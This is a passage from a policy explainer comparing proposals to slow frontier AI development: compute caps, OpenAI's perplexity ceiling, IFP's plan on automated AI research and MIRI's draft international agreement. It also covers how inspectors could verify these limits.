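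Westover's own stopgap requires much less judgement. It might bar companies from doing AI research with models less than six months old, or with any model made after January 2026. It could instead cap their research compute at zero, or at a tenth of its level at the end of 2026. These rules are crude, but an auditor could check a date or a quantity without deciding whether a model was safe.

In August, AI Futures Project, which published Westover's article on its blog, called a maximum risk level its best guess at the ideal system, such as less than a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Unlike a compute cap, such a rule would reward a company for choosing an algorithm that was safer but ten times less efficient. The group placed this option last because it needs the most preparation and gives a careless or malicious government the most room for abuse. The disagreement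 is therefore mainly about whether the science of risk assessment will be ready before regulators need it.

Longer safety tests before release would make users wait longer for new models. ChinaTalk says US regulation seems to be heading in this direction, but does not count such tests as pacing because delaying a release does not slow development.

### A ceiling on how well a model predicts

OpenAI's proposal also sets limits by capability, but starts from one technical measure. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on a ceiling that none would cross until people could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Altman and Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, later described a series of such ceilings. A company would move up a tier only after showing that it had protected itself against that tier's risks.

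The measure is "perplexity". To calculate it, a developer takes text or code that the model has not seen in training and checks what probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Log-perplexity is the loss described in the earlier section on pretraining, measured on a fixed set of text. Perplexity is e raised to that number, and is in effect the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91 on a sample of OpenAI's own code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, that is a perplexity of about 2.5. A later model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, began to solve open problems in mathematics.

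Small changes in the number can therefore come with large changes in ability, and nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know which ones. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) makes clear that this range is a forecast, not the ceiling he wants. He has not named a value for the ceiling.

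A perplexity ceiling has a clear advantage over a compute cap because it does not loosen when researchers or an AI system find a better pretraining method. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rush of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

But the ceiling would miss most progress in the other dimensions. The measurement uses the base model alone, with no tools and no time to reason. Pachocki acknowledges that a chain of thought makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Better scaffolding doesn't change the score either, and reinforcement learning comes after the measurement.

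OpenAI's history shows how large this gap could be. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although the two came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. An industry ceiling slightly below GPT-4's log-perplexity would have permitted most of that progress, including reasoning models such as o3. The measure would have been more useful since GPT-5.3, when OpenAI's base models began improving quickly again.

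Comparisons between companies are also difficult, because each splits text into tokens in its own way. Suppose one model divides a file of 1,000 bytes into 300 tokens and has an average loss of 0.80 per token, for a total of 240. Another divides the same file into 250 longer tokens. If its average loss is 0.96, its total is also 240, so it predicts the file equally well, but its log-perplexity looks much worse. Dividing the total by the number of bytes solves this, because the file's size in bytes is the same for every model. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested a measure of this kind.

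Microsoft avoided the problem because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's code, where it scored 0.819. A wider agreement would need a test set shared by all the developers that none of them had trained on. thezvi also wants Anthropic and Google to publish scores, even if outsiders can at first use them only to track each company's progress.

Under this ceiling, existing users would lose only the larger models they might have had. Smaller developers could keep growing until they reached the ceiling, and would gain on any leader already held there. Leaders would have reason to use their chips for post-training and longer answers in the meantime, so users might still see rapid improvement.

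A ceiling that companies agree among themselves may also be illegal. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that it could count under US competition law as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions cover only part of the problem, so the law firm recommends that companies involve the government and considers new legislation important. OpenAI has not explained what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. Pachocki's proposal also does not specify what would allow developers to go past the first ceiling or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

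### Moving resources out of the riskiest research

IFP would target self-improvement directly. Its plan is to identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company passed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, making AI models safer, or making society better able to withstand misuse.

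The effect on the five dimensions depends on thresholds that IFP has not set. Ordinary pretraining and post-training could continue below them. Inference and scaffolding for customers might grow faster, because the plan is designed to shift resources to them. IFP says "paced" research under its definition could still be much faster than today's. The plan would do more to prevent sudden jumps in capability than to slow present progress.

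This is one of the proposals that would burden users least, since one of IFP's criteria is that any policy should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. Another criterion is that a policy should not put more cautious companies at a disadvantage. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the same plan, that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its harms. Most of their recommendations would prepare the government to act later. One is to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US agency that tests frontier models, at least $84 million a year. Running Amodei's capability thresholds well would also require an agency of that kind.

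### A draft international agreement

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely. In 2025 it published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and separately limits post-training to 10^23. It also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

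These limits are far below the current frontier. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 6 × 10^23 operations on reinforcement learning for R1 and roughly 3 × 10^24 to pretrain the base model, so R1, released in January 2025, would have exceeded both limits. At the prices used earlier, a run of 10^24 operations costs less than $2 million. The agreement would therefore restrict many companies that no current law affects, and anyone with more than 16 H100 chips in one cluster would have to accept monitoring.

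The research ban exists because a compute cap alone would weaken as algorithms improved. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a model that now takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations would fit under the limit in less than four and a half years. felipecalerof argues more generally that a restriction gets harder to enforce as methods and chips improve, since more people can afford to break it. He expects a ban on research to have serious downsides, because it would restrict academics and startups as well as the leading companies.

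People could keep using existing models, which would run on monitored chips. 80,000 Hours likewise says of slowdowns in general that companies could stop building more powerful systems while people kept using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Scaffolding would mostly remain unrestricted, although the ban on dangerous research might cover the most advanced agent software. Westover wants the United States to attempt an international ban of this kind after its domestic stopgap.

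### What can an inspector see?

This table sets the instruments against the five dimensions. The last row is a rough judgement of how visible each activity is.

| Instrument | Pretraining | Post-training | Inference compute | Scaffolding | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and California thresholds | Duties for large runs, no cap | Counts towards the total | Missed | Missed | Missed |
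| Limit on each training run | Capped | Capped if it counts | Missed | Missed | Slowed indirectly |
| Cap, tax or maximum share for research compute | Limited | Limited | Limited for research only | Outsiders unaffected | Limited |
| Capability threshold with a safety case | Can be blocked | Can be blocked | Registered if tests allow long answers | Registered if tests use good software | Internal use can be blocked |
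| Perplexity ceiling | Capped | Missed | Missed | Missed | Only pretraining advances caught |
| IFP's plan | Depends on thresholds | Depends on thresholds | Encouraged for customers | Encouraged | Main target |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Capped at a low level | Capped at a lower level | Continues on monitored chips | Mostly missed | Some research banned |
| Ban on new data centres | Hit | Hit | Hit by accident | Missed | Hit |
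| **Visibility to an inspector** | High | Medium | Total visible, purpose much less so | Low | Low from outside, medium from inside |

Pretraining is the easiest to see because it needs a lot of hardware in one place for a long time. For this reason, the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considers computing power one of the most promising things to check. Governments could track where AI chips go, or require changes to the chips so that they help monitor or control their own use.

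An inspector could count a company's chips more easily than find out what they are used for. From outside, reinforcement learning can look like serving customers, so the inspector would need the company's training records to tell the two apart reliably. Those records would also help enforce a cap on research compute, because research compute depends on how a company divides its chips as well as on how many it has.

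Some of the necessary technology is still in early development. IFP recommends prizes for verification methods, test sites for monitoring hardware and a first data centre that outsiders could fully verify. It wants this work to begin now because agreements between countries that distrust each other would depend on it. Domestic rules need less new technology, since a government can send auditors into its own companies. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose simple limits with little further preparation, though better preparation would make them cheaper and more effective.

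For self-improvement, the auditors would have to see how a company's staff and agents use its models. A rule based on a model's age is comparatively simple to check, because the company knows when the model finished training and can record who has access to it. A risk-based rule is harder to check, because auditors would have to identify which interactions were automating AI research, and many of those look like normal programming.

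Capability and perplexity are easier to check in one respect, because an evaluator who has the model can rerun the test instead of reconstructing months of chip use. This works only for models the company makes available, and the result applies only to the version tested. A capability result also applies only to the software and token budget the evaluator used. A perplexity score does not depend on either, so it is simpler to verify but does not measure the capability they add.
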